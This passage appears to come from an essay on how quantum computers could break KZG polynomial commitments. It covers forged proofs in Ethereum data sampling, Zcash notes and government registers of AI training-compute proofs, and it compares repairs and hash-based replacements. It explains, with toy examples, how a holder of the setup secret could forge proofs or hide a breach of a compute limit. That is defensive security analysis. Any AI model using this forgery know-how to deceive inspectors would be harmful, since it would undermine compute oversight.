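Sometimes a forgery is discovered only when someone tries to use what the proof certified. Ethereum stores large batches of data for other networks, and its validators check that each batch is available by downloading a few random pieces, along with KZG openings that show the pieces belong to the batch. An attacker who knows τ could withhold the data and supply false pieces that pass this check. People would discover this when they tried to rebuild the whole batch and couldn't. Babbush and colleagues warn that by then the attacker could have halted the networks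 that needed the data and demanded a ransom.

Training claims are more like this last case, since there is no pool that could run out. An inspector could add up the computing in all the runs that a developer has reported to a register and compare the total with what the developer's chips could have done. That would catch a developer who claimed too much computing, but not one who hid a breach of a compute limit by claiming too little. The inspector would therefore depend mostly on a whistleblower, a leaked dataset or an attempt to repeat the training. Any of these might come years later or never, so a register could contain many forgeries even if none had been exposed.

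### Repairs that keep elliptic curves

The operators of a vulnerable system might prefer to keep its mathematics and change its parameters. The most obvious repair is a new ceremony on the same curve. This makes the old τ useless for new proofs, so someone who bought the number but has no quantum computer cannot forge them. Anyone with a quantum computer can still compute the new secret, whether participants start again or extend the old string. Suppose Dave adds a share of 7 to the toy string. The secret becomes 6 × 7 = 42, or 8 modulo 17, and the string becomes [1], [8], [13], [2]. An attacker who knew the 6 needs one more logarithm to find the 8. Ethereum's ceremony took 208 days, while Google's design for Bitcoin's curve would need about 20 minutes per logarithm.

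Frequent rotation helps only if each string expires before the attacker can recover its secret. But she can do half of the computation before the new string appears, because that half depends only on the generator [1], which normally stays the same. The other half takes about nine minutes on Bitcoin's curve. Babbush and colleagues cite a calculation in which 11 prepared machines working together are 6.5 times faster than one, which would bring the time below a minute and a half. An honest developer needs days to prove even a small training run, so the strings couldn't expire that quickly. Rotation could work against a machine that takes months, but the register would have to hold repeated ceremonies and correctly estimate the speed of the fastest machine in the world.

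Hashing a text to get fresh generators for every proof would make a dishonest developer repeat the quantum computation for each forgery. How much that protects the verifier depends on who chooses the text. If the text is the statement being proved, the developer can choose a false statement, take as long as she likes to compute a relation, and then submit the proof. A thousand forgeries at 20 minutes each would take her about two weeks. The verifier could instead choose the text and set a short deadline, but most honest training runs would miss it too.

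Keeping the string secret wouldn't protect the inspector against dishonest developers, who are her main worry, because developers need the string to make their commitments. Secrecy also comes too late for the existing strings, which anyone could already have downloaded. A similar kind of secrecy does protect some Bitcoin addresses, which show only a hash of the owner's public key until the owner spends the money. Until then, an attacker has no public key from which to compute the private key.

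Larger curves make each computation harder. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a 1,024-bit curve would need almost 5,000 logical qubits and about 64 times the running time of a 256-bit one. The table multiplies the running times given earlier for different machines by 64.

| Type of machine | 256-bit curve | 1,024-bit curve |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | 18 to 23 minutes | 19 to 25 hours |
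| Neutral atoms, faster design | about 10 days | nearly 2 years |
| Trapped ions | 25.7 days | about 4.5 years |
| Neutral atoms, smaller design | about 264 days | about 46 years |

The last column is simple multiplication, and each of these machines would need about four times as many logical qubits to run the larger problem. If the figures are taken at face value, a larger curve would be nearly useless against a fast machine but quite useful against a slow one. The researchers expect even this benefit to shrink, because bigger machines can use extra qubits to save time. They also think the first 1,024-bit curve may be broken soon after the first 256-bit one. I would not rely on a larger curve for a register meant to last decades.

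### What replacement involves

A lasting repair has to stop relying on the discrete logarithm. The leading replacement for KZG is a commitment that uses only hashes. To commit to f(X) = 3 + 2X, the prover evaluates f at many points and publishes the root of a Merkle tree of those values. To show that f(3) = 9, she uses the same division as in KZG. The quotient (f(X) − 9)/(X − 3) must be a polynomial, and here it is the constant 2.

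The verifier can check this from the values in the tree. At X = 2, f is 7, and (7 − 9)/(2 − 3) = 2. At X = 15, f is 16, and (16 − 9)/(15 − 3) is also 2 modulo 17. If the prover had claimed that f(3) = 15, the quotient would have been 8 at X = 2 and 10 at X = 15, so it could not be a constant.

For longer polynomials, a method called FRI repeatedly halves the number of coefficients by combining the even and odd ones with a random weight, until only a constant remains. The verifier checks each halving at a few random places. It tests the division at points chosen after the prover has published the Merkle root, rather than always at the same hidden point, τ, as in KZG, so a quantum computer has no fixed secret to recover.

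Renz divides a proof system into four layers: the equations that encode the computation, the commitments, the protocol that connects them, and the hashing that removes the need for interaction. In PLONK, KZG is a separate commitment layer, so designers can replace it and keep the circuit. Groth16 relies on a single pairing equation and has no separate commitment layer, so it needs a redesign. Inner-product systems that merge proofs also need one. ZKAudit uses the KZG version of Halo 2, so its designers could probably keep its training circuits.

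Keeping a circuit is safe only if it contains no elliptic-curve cryptography of its own. A circuit that checks an elliptic-curve signature on a dataset, for instance, would need a new signature scheme, which can be computationally demanding. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, lists a 131-fold gap with today's SNARKs as an open problem for proofs that check standard post-quantum signatures on identity documents.

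Hash-based proofs are larger and take longer to verify. Proofs that rely on *lattices*, grids of points in many dimensions, can be smaller. Ivezic reports lattice openings of tens of kilobytes for polynomials with about a billion coefficients, but he considers them a research-stage option. Lattice-based proofs also rely on newer assumptions than hash-based proofs do. SIKE, an encryption scheme from another post-quantum family, was a leading candidate for standardisation until researchers broke it with an ordinary computer in 2022.

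The usual security proofs for Fiat-Shamir assume that an attacker gives the hash function one input at a time, but a quantum attacker can give it a superposition of inputs. Researchers have extended the proofs to many hash-based designs under stated conditions, though someone still has to check that each deployed system meets them. This is a much smaller worry than a recoverable trapdoor, because no known quantum algorithm is as effective against a good hash function as Shor's algorithm is at recovering the trapdoor.

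### Ethereum's KZG commitments

Ethereum needs two separate migrations, one of which is to replace its own KZG commitments for sampling data. In April 2026, Babbush and colleagues wrote that researchers were still exploring replacements, mainly FRI and Merkle trees, which would probably need more bandwidth and storage. They called the replacement mandatory and said it has to happen before the first capable quantum computer exists.

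Developers have also built verifiers into programs on the blockchain. Upgrading Ethereum does not rewrite those programs, so each project has to replace its own verifier. A verifier that nobody can change will accept forgeries for as long as it runs. Projects whose administrators can pause withdrawals or override a proof have some protection until they replace theirs. Some projects already use hash-based proofs called STARKs. IPTF's *PQ Threat Landscape*, a page on an Ethereum website, lists STARKs as quantum-safe and in use on networks built on top of Ethereum.

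### Zcash's recoverable notes

Zcash activated Ironwood on 28 July 2026 and closed Orchard to new deposits, two months after a researcher found the missing constraint in Orchard's circuit. According to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC, Zcash's currency. By mid-August, more than 1.5 million ZEC had entered Ironwood, though some of it may have come from elsewhere.

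Ironwood still relies on Halo 2, so it is not quantum-safe, but its notes are *quantum-recoverable*, meaning that a later protocol could tell real notes from forged ones. In a toy example, an attacker could pass off an older note with amount 3 and blinding 5 as one with amount 9 and blinding 12. An Ironwood wallet has to calculate the blinding by hashing the note's contents, including the amount. If the hash for amount 9 is 7, a note with amount 9 and blinding 12 is visibly forged. The attacker would have to find contents whose hash matches the blinding she needs.

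Today's verifier does not check that hash. A future recovery protocol would check it, so that owners could move their money to a safe pool after Zcash's developers disabled the current one. Hopwood and Grigg describe this protocol only in outline and deliberately leave many design decisions open. The developers have not yet chosen its proof system. For the plan to work, they must turn off the vulnerable protocols before an attack becomes possible. Hopwood and Grigg warn that funds still in Sapling would then become inaccessible.

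A developer whose only public commitment to her weights is a KZG or Pedersen commitment can prepare similarly by publishing an ordinary hash of the weights and random padding alongside it now, with a reliable date. She can then make a hash-based proof about the same weights later.

### A long-lived register of training proofs

If a government agency expects inspectors to use its register of training proofs for 20 years, the register should record which proof system each entry uses and whether that system can withstand a quantum computer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes something close to this for audits of AI systems. The audit's designer fills in a table of five properties, including post-quantum security, and must justify each one that the chosen proof system lacks. The designer would have to mark systems that use KZG or Groth16 as lacking post-quantum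 security.

When a hash-based replacement is ready, the agency could begin a transition period in which developers submit both an old proof and a new one about the same W, D and circuit. Renz recommends a similar overlap for blockchains. The agency must require at least the new proof by the time anyone could have τ, because a register that accepts either format would still accept forged old proofs.

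The agency should also announce early when it will stop accepting the old format. Renz's own estimate is that replacing a proof system takes three to five years, including audits and the retirement of the old verifier. Zcash upgraded in two months, but it kept its proof system. The European Union's roadmap sets the end of 2030 as the target for moving high-risk systems to post-quantum cryptography. To finish by then, the agency would have to start by the end of 2027 if the work takes three years. If it takes five, the agency should have started by the end of 2025.

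A government agency has an advantage over a blockchain because it can set a deadline without persuading thousands of independent users to agree. It still has to make sure that inspectors elsewhere stop using old copies of the verifier.

Closing the old format too early would make honest developers switch to more expensive hash-based proving sooner than necessary, and might leave some unable to register a proof at all. If the agency closed it too late, it could not tell honest old-format proofs from forged ones among entries made after the first quantum computer capable of recovering the setup secret, so the honest developers would have to prove those claims again. The agency could keep earlier entries if its records had reliable dates.
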